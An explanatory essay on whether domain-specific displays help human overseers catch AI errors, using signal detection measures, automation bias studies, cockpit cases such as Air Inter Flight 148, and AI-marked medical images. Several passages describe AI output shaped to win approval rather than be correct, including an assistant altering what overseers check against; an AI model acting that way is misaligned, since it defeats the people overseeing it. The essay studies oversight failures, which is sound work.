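# Whether domain-specific interfaces change what human overseers of AI can catch

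## What it means for an overseer to catch an error

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means having a person, the overseer, review what an AI system produces, with the power to accept, correct or reject it. A radiologist who reads a scan that software has already marked is an overseer, and so is a programmer who reviews code from an AI assistant. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems so that people can "correctly interpret the high-risk AI system's output", as quoted in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025).

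Overseers see an AI system's work through some representation, such as prose, a diagram, code, a graph or a number on a dial. A domain-specific interface is a display or notation based on the conventions of one field, such as the structural formulas chemists draw or the code programmers read. It seems reasonable to expect that a chemist will spot a mistake sooner in a formula than in a paragraph about it, but also to worry that the formula will get less scrutiny than it should because it looks like a chemist's work. Deciding between these possibilities requires a way to measure what an overseer catches.

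### A decision on each output

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide oversight into monitoring, or checking a system's behaviour against a benchmark, and intervention, which can mean correcting an output, halting a process or passing a case to someone else. They treat monitoring as a signal detection task, as Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) had done for inaccurate and unfair outputs in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. The overseer looks for cues that something is wrong and intervenes once the evidence seems strong enough. This works only if a cue is present and the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. Gaube and colleagues' list of cues includes broken rules of the field and disagreement between an output and a valid outside benchmark. An interface can affect both, since a notation may make a broken rule visible and a separate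 instrument may supply the benchmark. If a wrong output leaves no cue in the representation, the overseer will not find it just by being careful.

Two rates measure an overseer's performance. The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer flags as wrong. The wrong outputs that the overseer accepts are cases of overreliance. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the overseer flags as wrong. Suppose an assistant produces 100 outputs, 20 of them wrong, and an overseer checks them once with display A and once with display B.

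| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs flagged, of 20 | 12 | 15 |
| Correct outputs flagged, of 80 | 8 | 20 |
| Hit rate | 60% | 75% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 25% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.53 | 1.35 |

The last row needs some explaining. Imagine that each output gives the overseer an impression of wrongness, which varies from one output to the next. The impressions from correct outputs form a bell curve, and those from wrong outputs form a second curve of the same width, further up the scale. The overseer picks a threshold and flags everything above it. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations:

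d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve with that proportion of the area below it. For display A, z(0.60) is 0.253 and z(0.10) is −1.282, so d′ is 1.53. For display B, the values are 0.674 and −0.674, so d′ is 1.35.

An overseer with display B catches three more errors because they flag more of everything, but they are worse at telling errors from correct outputs. If an overseer with display A flagged outputs as readily, letting the false-alarm rate rise to 25%, they would catch about 80% of the errors, or 16 of the 20. Keeping display A and asking the overseer to flag more readily is therefore a better way to catch more errors. An overseer who flags every output has a hit rate of 100% without distinguishing errors from correct outputs, so a hit rate alone cannot show that an interface helps.

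If overseers will not shift their thresholds, the choice of display depends on the harm from each kind of mistake as well as on sensitivity. Display B prevents three missed errors but adds twelve false alarms, so it is better if a missed error does more harm than four false alarms. With only 20 wrong outputs, the standard error of each d′ is about 0.34, so a gap of 0.18 between two displays could easily be due to chance.

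The arithmetic also depends on the wrong outputs being honest errors, such as a misread number or a forgotten case, whose cues are accidental. Manipulation is output shaped, by training or by intent, to win approval whether or not it is right, so it doesn't require a plan on the system's part. If a developer trains an assistant on people's ratings, the training discourages the mistakes that raters notice and spares, or even rewards, the ones they miss. This moves the bell curve for wrong outputs closer to the curve for correct ones on the scale the overseer relies on. Gaube and colleagues list spotting malicious manipulation alongside detecting inaccurate outputs among the things overseers do. The two need separate tests, because a d′ measured on honest errors will probably overstate how well a display helps overseers catch errors that have been shaped to win approval.

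### The overseer and the display as one system

Distributed cognition, the study of thinking as something that people, tools and displays do together, suggests that an overseer's sensitivity depends on the tools and displays as well as the person. *Distributed Cognition* (Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh, 2000) proposes this approach as a foundation for research on how people use computers, and rests it on two principles. The first is that a process is cognitive because of how its elements work together, wherever they are, so the right unit to study may be a whole ship's bridge or airline cockpit, with one sailor or pilot as a part of it. The second is that a wider range of events counts as thinking. Remembering in a cockpit, for example, involves what goes on in the pilots' heads, the objects they handle and the representations they pass to one another, so even a complete theory of individual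 memory would not explain how it works.

Hollan and colleagues argue that cognition can be spread across the members of a group, between a mind and the material things around it, and through time, when the products of earlier work change what people do later. A professional notation is an example of the last kind. They describe culture as a process that accumulates partial solutions to common problems, so that people don't have to start from scratch, but they add that it can also blind people to other ways of thinking. Notations carry the same risk, because a reader who has learned to read a diagram may stop asking what it omits.

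If the theory of distributed cognition is right, a d′ belongs to an overseer using a particular display, and a new display creates a new system with its own d′. Designers can also unknowingly remove something useful, as cockpit makers did when they replaced the round airspeed dial. Hutchins found that pilots used the dial's layout more than the number. The theory does not predict whether a new display will help overseers catch errors. It holds that people offload mental effort onto their surroundings whenever practical, and an overseer who does that with a faulty display takes on its fault.

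### When people lean on the machine

Automation bias is a well-studied failing in which people let an automated aid replace their own search for and weighing of evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which the aid's cues are used as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias produces commission errors, in which people follow the aid's wrong advice, and omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the aid did not flag it.

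*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment with software that warns doctors about unsafe prescriptions. Correct support from the software cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to give an alert it should have given, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people working without it. Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi found that people with decision support spent a smaller share of their time viewing the information needed for a check, and that when the support was wrong, less checking was associated with more errors. Omission errors, where people miss a problem the software didn't flag, are hard for interface designers to address because a missing alert looks the same on the screen as a clean prescription.

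It also matters whether people miss the contrary evidence or see it and still defer to the system. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes weak automation bias, in which users follow the system without consulting easily available evidence, from strong automation bias, in which they know of that evidence and follow the system anyway. A better display could plausibly prevent the weak form by putting the evidence where users cannot overlook it, but it is harder to see how a display could prevent the strong form.

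Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments from the previous ten years, with 19,774 participants, to find out what increases or reduces automation bias. Professional experience and knowledge of the field protected people most, though far from completely. In one of the experiments, Bond and colleagues had 30 physicians read electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. When the accompanying computer diagnosis was wrong, accuracy fell from about 85% to 42% among trainee heart specialists and from about 86% to 27% among the other physicians, even though they could all read the recording themselves.

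In an experiment by Horowitz and Kahn with 9,000 participants, people with minimal knowledge of AI tended to avoid the system's advice, those with moderate knowledge relied on it too heavily, and those who knew most struck the best balance. Heavy workload, time pressure, difficult tasks, and seeing the AI's answer before forming a view all increased overreliance on AI in the experiments that Romeo and Conti reviewed. Having people judge first also has drawbacks. In a study by Cabitza and colleagues, people who did so either clung to their judgment or, when the AI agreed with them, became complacent.

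The evidence conflicts on whether accountability reduces automation bias. Goddard and colleagues' 2012 review proposed it as a remedy, but Romeo and Conti find no empirical support for it. They point to an experiment by Kupfer and colleagues in which 93 people chose job candidates from an AI dashboard. Stressing responsibility made no significant difference to how thoroughly people checked, while telling them that the system could err did. However, *Check the box!*, the report of that experiment, cites flight simulations in which responsibility for performance or accuracy did reduce the bias.

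A few researchers doubt that automation bias is the right name for what happens. In three of the 35 studies, including one with 124 police officers, people took advice that matched what they already thought and resisted advice that did not, which is ordinary confirmation bias. Romeo and Conti reply that confirmation bias cannot explain why radiologists in another study rated AI advice as poorer but relied on it anyway. Their reply is somewhat convincing, although both biases could well affect the same person.

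### Two expectations about displays

The hopeful view of specialised displays comes from engineers who worked on industrial control. Vicente and Rasmussen's *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II* begins with the observation that nobody can see the properties that matter in a complex technical system with the unaided eye, so the interface has to show them. If a cooling circuit is losing water, a panel of gauges may show every number the operator needs, but the operator still has to work out that more water is going in than coming out. A display that draws inflow and outflow as two bars, with a line joining their tops, shows the leak as a slope in that line.

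The theory in *Ecological interface design* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1992) distinguishes three levels at which people control a system: by practised skill, by rules that tie a familiar sign to an action, and by reasoning from knowledge of how the system works. It holds that an interface should support all three without forcing people into harder thinking than the task demands. A later book chapter, *Ecological Interface Design* (2000), says the screen should show the constraints on the work, including its goals, the laws of physics, the structure of the organisation and the physical form of the equipment. The chapter assumes that showing these constraints will greatly improve performance. *Coping with human errors through system design*, by Rasmussen and Vicente, argues that neither training nor design can remove human error completely, so interfaces should help people recover from it.

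A display can help overseers catch errors in AI output by making broken rules visible. For example, a carbon atom with five bonds breaks a rule of chemistry. A chemist can see the fifth bond in a structural formula, but a sentence about the compound may not mention it. However, a display can only show violations of the constraints it draws, so a molecule that obeys every bonding rule but is the wrong molecule will look correct.

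The pessimistic view is that a professional-looking display makes people trust the output more than they should. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, cite studies in which adding an explanation raised people's trust in an AI's recommendation, in one case regardless of the explanation's quality. Romeo and Conti report that people find longer explanations more plausible, and that visual ones may strengthen misplaced trust. In Kupfer and colleagues' hiring experiment, people checked less when a dashboard gave each candidate a single matching score than when it gave separate scores for education, skills and personality. Their decisions were no worse, however, so less checking does not always do measurable harm.

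A plain paragraph may make an overseer less watchful just as a polished diagram may, so prose is not a neutral baseline for comparing interfaces. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, raises the concern that fluent, assured language conveys more confidence than the output warrants, but notes that the studies it found had not tested this directly.

### Checking, and what it costs

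Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. Their example is a maze. If an AI says only that a path leads from entrance to exit, the overseer must either trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the overseer can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this with NP-complete problems in computer science, for which every known method of finding a solution can take an enormously long time, but checking a proposed solution is quick.

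Fok and Weld then sort 29 published results by whether the explanation allowed such a check, and by whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 cases the explanation did not allow a check, and the pair did not do better. In the five cases where it did, the pair did better. Three more cases showed a gain without a check, but people in those cases gained just as much from the AI's recommendation and a confidence score alone. The split is impressive, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations counted as checkable, and they did so with the published results in front of them.

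An explanation's format does little by itself to determine whether an overseer can catch an error. An overseer can confirm where Einstein was born from highlighted words in a trusted encyclopedia article, but can't confirm that a film review is favourable from highlighted praise, because the critic may go on to pan the film. Some checks can confirm an answer but not rule it out. A valid path drawn through a maze shows that the maze has a solution, but a path that runs through a wall doesn't prove that it has none. A check that works for one question may also fail for another. If the task is to say which of three exits is nearest, one drawn path hardly helps. Fok and Weld conjecture that showing the shortest path to each exit would be enough, though the overseer would have to trust that each path really is the shortest.

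An overseer who catches an error may still be unable to correct it. Fok and Weld imagine two people who can perfectly tell when an AI is right, in a task where it is right only 10% of the time. The person who is 80% accurate alone reaches 82% with the AI (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80), while the person who is 50% accurate alone reaches 55%.

How much an explanation helps an overseer depends on how far it reduces the time and effort needed to check an output, compared with accepting it or doing the task oneself. A partial aid can be worth having if it reduces that effort enough, and Fok and Weld expect that a path drawn for 90% of the way would still help. People cope badly when checking still takes a lot of time and effort. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave teaching staff and other specialists 20 minutes to oversee an AI's grading of 82 student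 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. In an experiment that Romeo and Conti describe, Buçinca and colleagues reduced overreliance by making people think harder, for example by having them decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, but participants preferred the simpler explanations that had protected them less.

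Checking the path also requires that the maze on the page be the real one. If the AI had redrawn the maze, it could have left out a wall, and an overseer tracing the path would find no error. The encyclopedia example likewise depends on the AI not having written the article. Fok and Weld point out that an explanation need not be faithful to how the AI reached its answer, as long as a person can use it to verify the answer. That holds even for an assistant intent on winning approval, provided it cannot alter what the overseer checks against.

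An overseer therefore needs to ask who or what produces a representation. An assistant's own account includes its summary, its stated reasons and any diagram it draws of its own work, any of which can repeat an error or obscure it. An independent display comes from an instrument, program or environment that the assistant did not create. Examples include a thermometer reading, a compiler's error message and a web page as the server delivered it. The same format can be either. A graph is independent if a laboratory instrument plots it from its own measurements, but it is part of the assistant's account if the assistant draws it to illustrate its conclusion.

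A check can be more or less independent of the assistant it is checking. An assistant may write the tests that a computer then runs, in which case the computer produces the result independently but the assistant still chooses what to test. The assistant may also choose which of several readings to show. Instruments can break, and they measure only what they were built to measure, so an overseer with an independent display still has to know what a normal reading looks like.

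## The airliner cockpit

Airline pilots oversee an autopilot using many independent displays. Instruments for speed, height and rate of descent show what the aircraft is doing, regardless of what the crew believe they have told the autopilot to do. Pilots also spend years learning what normal readings look like. This makes some errors easy to catch, because pilots can see a wrong value at a glance. But trained crews have also failed to act on clear signs of danger in front of them.

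### Markers on the airspeed dial

In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, Hutchins describes how the crew of a McDonnell Douglas MD-80, a mid-sized jet, slow down for landing without stalling. An airliner's wings suit fast flight, and below a certain speed they no longer produce enough lift. Extending the slats and flaps, movable panels on the front and rear edges of the wings, lowers that speed. The minimum safe speed for each panel position depends on the aircraft's weight. Fast air puts heavy loads on the panels, so the crew can't fully extend them early and must make each change near the right speed.

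About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, while the workload is still light, the pilot who is not flying reads the aircraft's weight from a display on the fuel panel. In Hutchins's illustration it is 121,600 pounds. That pilot turns a booklet of speed cards to the page for 122,000 pounds and puts it where both pilots can see it. The card gives minimum speeds of 227 knots (nautical miles per hour) with the slats and flaps retracted, 177 with the slats out and 152 with the flaps at 15 degrees, and a landing speed of 128 with the flaps at 40 degrees. The pilot who is not flying reads the speeds aloud, and the pilot flying reads them back. Each pilot then slides four markers, called speed bugs, to those speeds on the edge of their own airspeed dial.

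As the aircraft slows, the needle turns towards the marker at 227. When it gets close, the pilot flying calls for the next wing setting, and the other pilot checks the speed and moves the handle. With the markers, the pilots only have to know what each region of the dial means and see which one the needle is in. Otherwise, they would have to remember the speeds and the wing setting for each, read the current speed off the scale and compare the numbers.

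Another marker, orange and inside the dial, shows the target speed. On final approach, the pilot not flying must call out any difference of more than five knots from the target. The base of the orange marker is about ten knots wide, so the pilot can check, without subtracting, whether the needle points to any part of it. The designers had not planned this. An engineer who wrote the specification for a similar Boeing dial told Hutchins that the specification did not state the width of the base. The drawings kept the base narrow so that it would never hide more than one large tick on the scale.

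Hutchins objects to calling the markers a memory aid because they don't improve the pilot's memory. Instead, they give the pilot a different and easier task, and in his account the cockpit as a whole remembers the speeds. This helps oversight because the crew do the slow part of the check early, when they have time, and the check that remains takes only a glance when they are busy.

The procedure also gives each pilot several chances to catch the other's mistakes. Swapping two digits is probably the most common slip in reading the card. If one pilot sets a marker at 125 instead of 152, the other may notice on final approach, when both have to compare their markers with the card and with each other's dials. Each card shows the weight it applies to as well as the speeds, and it sits a few inches below the weight display, so either pilot can see whether they have turned to the wrong page. At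 500 feet the pilot not flying calls out the height, speed and rate of descent, for example "plus four, seven down" for four knots fast and descending at 700 feet per minute, so that the pilot flying, whose eyes are busy, can check by listening.

Nearly all of these checks compare one copy of the speeds with another, so they expose copying errors. But if the weight display were wrong, the card, the spoken numbers and both dials would all give the same wrong speeds. A pilot could then notice the error only by remembering the usual speeds for such an aircraft. Hutchins observed more than 100 flights from the cockpit and never saw a crew fail to set the speeds. But his account is deliberately simplified and doesn't count the errors that crews made or caught, so it explains how a display can make an error visible but not how often crews catch one.

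### A descent of 3.3 or 33

On 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 flying from Lyon to Strasbourg as Air Inter Flight 148 hit a mountain in the dark, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. Its autopilot had two modes that could control a descent. In flight path angle mode the pilot set a slope in degrees, and in vertical speed mode a rate in feet per minute. The same knob set both values and the same small window displayed them, with the rate shortened to hundreds of feet per minute. According to *Airbus A320-111*, an account by the US Federal Aviation Administration, a slope of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3" and a rate of 3,300 feet per minute as "-33".

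The captain had told his co-pilot that they would descend at 3.3 degrees. The aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute.

| | Descent intended | Descent flown |
|---|---|---|
| Figures for that setting in the window | -3.3 | -33 |
| Rate of descent | about 800 ft/min | 3,300 ft/min |
| Angle of the path | 3.3° | about 11° |
| Height lost per nautical mile | about 350 ft | about 1,180 ft |

An aircraft's rate of descent is its ground speed multiplied by the tangent of its descent angle. At 140 knots it covers about 14,200 feet per minute, so at an angle of 3.3° it descends about 820 feet per minute. The French Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) gives a similar rate, 800 feet per minute, for the planned slope. The crew left 5,000 feet about a minute before the crash. At 800 feet per minute they would still have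 been above 4,000 feet, but they hit the mountain at about 2,620 feet.

The investigators could not establish why the aircraft descended so fast, but they rated two explanations as "quite probable". The captain may have believed the autopilot was in flight path angle mode when he had forgotten to switch it or had pressed the wrong button, as an identical one beside the knob changed the units of altitude. Or he may have meant to use vertical speed mode and dialled in 33 automatically because it was the figure from his briefing. They considered a fault in the control panel not very probable. Their frequency estimates support this ranking. Crews made mode errors that went unnoticed for some time about once in 100,000 flying hours, while the known fault that corrupted a selected value occurred about once in a million, although the second figure comes from a single faulty unit.

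In its analysis, the Commission of Investigation could not demonstrate that the layout had caused the accident, but in its recommendations it called aspects of the panel and instruments a contributory factor. The design made the error easy to commit and hard to see. The letters showing the mode were a third the size of the digits, and a pilot could read them only from directly in front. The mode button was some distance from the knob, so a pilot in a hurry could set a value and start the descent without touching the button. Pilots also couldn't tell the mode from the feel of the knob. One click changed the slope by 0.1 degrees or the rate by 100 feet per minute, so starting from zero, the captain would have turned it 33 clicks in either mode.

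The window displayed only what the crew had asked for, while other instruments showed what the aircraft was doing. The vertical speed indicator's needle reached the end of its scale at 2,000 feet per minute, and the display turned amber and stayed that way for about 40 seconds, until the crash. Beyond the end of the scale, the rate appeared only as two digits, again in hundreds of feet. At 3,300 feet per minute, the instrument would therefore have read 33, the same digits the captain had in mind.

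Twenty-eight seconds before the crash, the captain noticed that the aircraft was flying too fast and extended the airbrakes, apparently without asking why it was speeding up. The cockpit recording has no sign of the height check due nine nautical miles from the radio beacon, where the aircraft was already about 550 feet too low. The co-pilot had caught other errors during the flight, correcting a wrong altimeter setting and twice pointing out that the captain was turning too tightly onto the approach. The Commission of Investigation's *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* (1993) contain a possible reason why the crew caught those errors but missed the height error. The navigation screen could draw the aircraft's position on a map, but no screen drew its height against the planned descent or the ground below.

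The crew's inexperience and poor teamwork matter too. The captain had flown the A320 for 162 hours and the co-pilot for 61. The Commission of Investigation's *Steps Taken and Additional Recommendations* (1993) lists their teamwork as one of the main factors in the accident. They had never flown together, and they left out several announcements that airline procedure required. The callouts that Hutchins describes as protecting an MD-80 crew work only if the pilots make them.

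### After the accident

The display in the window now shows a vertical speed as "-3300". The investigators had also asked for the target value to appear on each pilot's main flight display, and according to the FAA it does. Writing out the number removes the resemblance between 3.3 and 33, but the autopilot can still be in a mode that the crew did not expect. Airbus' *Inappropriate V/S Target during Autoflight Mode Reversion* describes an aircraft that was climbing when its crew selected a higher altitude, and the autopilot switched to vertical speed mode. Three clicks, a white box around the new mode and ten seconds of flashing guidance bars alerted the crew to the change. The aircraft still descended at 2,600 feet per minute, and it was 1,400 feet above the ground by the time the pilots had taken over and it began to climb.

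The failure on Flight 148 might have been specific to two inexperienced pilots who worked badly together. Johnson and Pritchett (1995), in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, put 12 other airline pilots in a similar position. They averaged 9,800 flying hours, though none on the A320. The pilots flew approaches in a simulator at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, believing the experiment was about landing in poor visibility with a head-up display, a glass screen that shows flight information against the view ahead. An experimenter acted as co-pilot and entered the autopilot settings they asked for. On the fourth approach, the experimenter deliberately used vertical speed mode, which turned a gentle descent into one of about 3,200 feet per minute.

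One pilot noticed the steep attitude at once and needed only to ask for the right mode. Another took manual control in time, after losing about 1,500 feet. Six more took over about 500 feet above the ground, too late to avoid a crash, and four never acted. If only timely responses count, the hit rate was 2 in 12.

All 12 pilots saw that something was wrong and commented on the rate of descent, which their main displays showed in full digits. Some asked for airbrakes or a slightly shallower angle, and many hesitated because they were confused or thought the angle they had requested required that rate of descent. Only two noticed the mode labels, and only after taking control. A clearer number would probably not have been enough for these pilots, because they already had one and explained it away.

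A trained crew would probably fail less often than the pilots in this experiment did. These pilots were new to the head-up display and to flight path angle mode, the experimenters had drawn their attention towards the runway, and the person playing the co-pilot gave no help. All 12 used the same displays, so the experiment doesn't show how much a better display would have helped.

Johnson and Pritchett also describe two real incidents involving the same confusion. Near San Diego in 1990, a crew descended well below the permitted altitude before they realised and climbed away. At Gatwick in 1988, a ground proximity warning alerted the crew. This warning is based on measurements such as height above the terrain, so it works even if the pilots have misunderstood what the autopilot is doing.

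Air Inter had not installed ground proximity warnings on its A320s. Early versions had produced so many false alarms in French trials in the 1970s that the government declined to require them. The United States did require them, and the FAA reports an average of 2.8 crashes of this kind a year in the five years before 1975 and no more than two in any year afterwards. This comparison cannot rule out other causes, but from 1983 to 1991 at least 35 crews told a confidential reporting system that a warning had prevented an accident. A warning that is often false can still be worth having if it can prevent a crash and a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary climb.

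### When the aid gives wrong advice

Nobody can test whether the crew of Flight 148 would have watched their instruments more closely without the autopilot, but Skitka's team made a similar comparison in a laboratory for *Automation*, a report for the US space agency NASA. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map and pressing a button when certain events occurred. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The team told this group that the aid could be wrong or miss events, but that the gauges and other instruments were always accurate.

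Each student faced 100 events over eight trials. The aid was right on 88, failed to announce six, and for the other six gave an instruction that conflicted with the instruments.

| Average per participant | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.9 | none given |
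| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed about 41% of the events that it failed to announce, while those without it missed 3% of the same events. The aid also gave wrong instructions on six events, and students who had it followed 65% of those instructions. Only one of these students followed none, and 23% followed all six. The totals suggest that students without the aid handled nearly all of those six events correctly.

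The aid still improved performance because it helped people with ordinary events more often than it misled them on the others. But if the 12 events it got wrong had been the dangerous ones, five extra correct responses overall would hardly have made up for the mistakes.

The students guessed that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so overrating it does not explain why they followed it. Checking was also easy, since the gauges were on the same screen and the students knew they were accurate. Easy checking evidently does not guarantee that people will check, at least when another task needs their constant attention. However, the students were doing a simplified task for course credit, and pilots have more training and more to lose.

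In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied professional pilots of "glass cockpits", in which computer screens replace most of the dials. The pilots flew simulated flights in which they could make omission and commission errors. One event was a false engine-fire warning. When the pilots later described how they made their decisions, they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. A pilot who had acted on the warning could therefore sincerely recall other evidence of a fire.

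These false memories are a problem for studies that ask overseers whether they checked an AI system's work, because someone who remembers seeing confirmation may not have seen any. People may also leave out cues they did use. In Johnson and Pritchett's study, most of the pilots who took control late did so soon after a radar altimeter reading appeared at 500 feet, but only one later mentioned it as a cue. Recording where people look and what they open would be safer than relying on their reports.

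The experimenters also made some pilots accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect. However, Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other cues and less likely to make errors. They made this comparison only after seeing the data, and it does not show that feeling accountable made pilots check more. Careful pilots may be more inclined both to feel accountable and to check.

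### A second person, training and new displays

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation did not flag and to follow its wrong instructions. The MD-80 crew's checks may work better because the procedure requires each pilot to set a separate dial and compare it with the other's. Two people looking at the same recommendation have no second result to compare, and each may assume that the other is checking.

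In the same experiment, teaching people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. In later experiments with students and professional pilots, similar training did reduce the students' omission errors. These results suggest that training can help, but they don't show which errors it will prevent. The later experiments also included improved displays and explicit instructions to verify what the automation did, but the bias and the false memories of the engine fire persisted in crews.

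Automation bias can evidently persist after a display is changed, but some changes can still be useful. The ground proximity warning, for example, interrupts the crew, so it does not depend on their deciding to look.

### From autopilots to AI assistants

A cockpit aid deals with a few known quantities, such as speed, height and weight. Each has a unit, an instrument that measures it and limits that the crew know in advance. The speed markers work because the card supplies the right values before the approach begins. There is usually no such card when an AI assistant drafts a plan or summarises a body of evidence. The method can still work for parts of an output. Someone who asks for a cost estimate, for example, could first mark a plausible range on a chart and then see where the estimate falls, but they would have to set the range themselves.

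Mode confusion probably carries over more directly. If either of the explanations that the investigators preferred is right, the autopilot on Flight 148 followed its settings correctly, but those settings weren't what the captain wanted. An AI assistant can likewise give a correct answer to a question the user didn't mean to ask. Asked for last year's sales, it may use the calendar year when the user meant the financial year, and the total will look just as plausible. Displaying the dates beside the total would help users notice the mismatch, as the two extra zeros in "-3300" help pilots, but in both cases only if they read the display.

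The error rates do not carry over to checking AI output. The crew of Flight 148 had less than a minute, whereas someone reviewing a report from an AI assistant may have hours. But checking a claim in the report may take many minutes, while checking a gauge takes a glance. Skitka's students also knew which instruments they could trust completely, while people who check AI output often don't know what they can trust that much. It is unclear which of these differences matters most.

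We can also learn very little about manipulation from the cockpit studies, because nobody trains autopilots on pilots' approval. The 33 on Flight 148 matched the captain's expectation only by accident.

Aviation's methods for improving teamwork may be more useful. Shively, Lachter and colleagues compare the problems of working with automation to those that led airlines to develop crew resource management, which trains crew members to draw on one another's knowledge and skills. An AI assistant could adopt part of this by stating its assumptions at fixed points, much as a co-pilot calls out the speed. But a co-pilot reads the speed from a separate instrument, whereas the assistant would be reporting on itself.

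## Medical images marked by AI

A radiologist can check AI advice against the image itself, which is independent of the AI because a scanner or X-ray machine produces it before the AI processes it. Any category, score or mark that the AI adds is part of the advice being checked. But an image is harder to read than an airspeed dial, and two specialists can disagree about what the same shadow is.

### Categories, scores, boxes and heatmaps

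The simplest AI advice is a category, such as "normal" or a grade on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram (a breast X-ray) looks. A score rates suspicion, often out of 100. A box or outline marks a region, and a heatmap, also called a saliency map, colours each part of the image by how much it contributed to the AI's output. Commercial systems combine these forms. A display pictured in Healthcare in Europe's *An additional set of eyes* shows a risk category for the whole examination and scores for individual regions, and marks calcium deposits with diamonds and soft tissue lesions with circles.

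| Form of advice | What the reader can check against the image | Error that leaves no sign |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Whether a full reading of the image gives the same result | Which feature the AI misjudged |
| Score | The same, with low scores as a hint to doubt the advice | A mistake with a high score |
| Box | Whether the marked spot is really a lesion | A lesion outside every box |
| Heatmap | Whether the coloured area matters for the diagnosis | The right area, wrongly interpreted |

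An AI that only names a condition saves radiologists little work. In *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025), radiologists noted that when given a label such as "pneumothorax" (air trapped around a lung), they still had to find and describe the problem themselves. They worked much faster when the AI also supplied its reasoning in prose and a draft report, although they still confirmed every finding. Scores can be misread as probabilities. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, warns that a score of 87 does not mean an 87% chance of cancer.

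### Two experiments from 2023

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested what happens when the suggested category is wrong. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the system credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong | Difference |
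|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

Anyone who graded a mammogram correctly despite a wrong suggestion must have rejected the suggestion, so the third column gives a minimum for the hit rate. But all the radiologists had advice on every mammogram, so the experiment compares one set of mammograms with another rather than aided reading with unaided reading. *Augmentation or erosion?* also cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated.

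Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether image explanations would protect people from a faulty model. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes their experiment. In it, 457 hospital clinicians, none recruited as radiologists, judged the cause of patients' acute respiratory failure. Each case included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They saw predictions from a standard model in some cases and a systematically biased one in others, and about half of them also saw explanations on the image.

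Without AI the clinicians were 73.0% accurate. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with explanations. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with explanations. The explanations recovered about two points of that loss, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The interval is too wide to show that explanations are useless, but even a gain of 7.2 points would have left much of the 11.3-point loss in place. Jabbour concluded that a clinician has to understand what an explanation means before it can help.

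### Can a heatmap reveal an error?

Developers offer heatmaps assuming that a reader will notice when the AI has relied on the wrong part of an image. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested that assumption by computer, without human readers. They trained two classifiers on chest X-rays from one American hospital, then ran them at that hospital, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings that the classifiers flagged were false, depending on the classifier and the site, so there were many errors to detect.

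The researchers scored each flagged finding by how strongly its heatmap concentrated on the chest rather than the rest of the image. If heatmaps reveal errors, correct findings should score higher than false ones. They measured this as the probability that a randomly chosen correct finding outscores a randomly chosen false one, where 50% is chance. For one classifier, the probability was 48% at the original hospital, 49% at Stanford and 62% in Hanoi. Using the classifier's own confidence as the score gave higher figures of 65%, 61% and 69%. Adding the heatmap score to a detector that already used confidence never improved it by more than about one point, and made it worse in Hanoi.

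This is partly because, for networks with a common type of final layer, one popular kind of heatmap is an exact rearrangement of the number behind the classifier's decision, so it cannot be used to independently check that decision.

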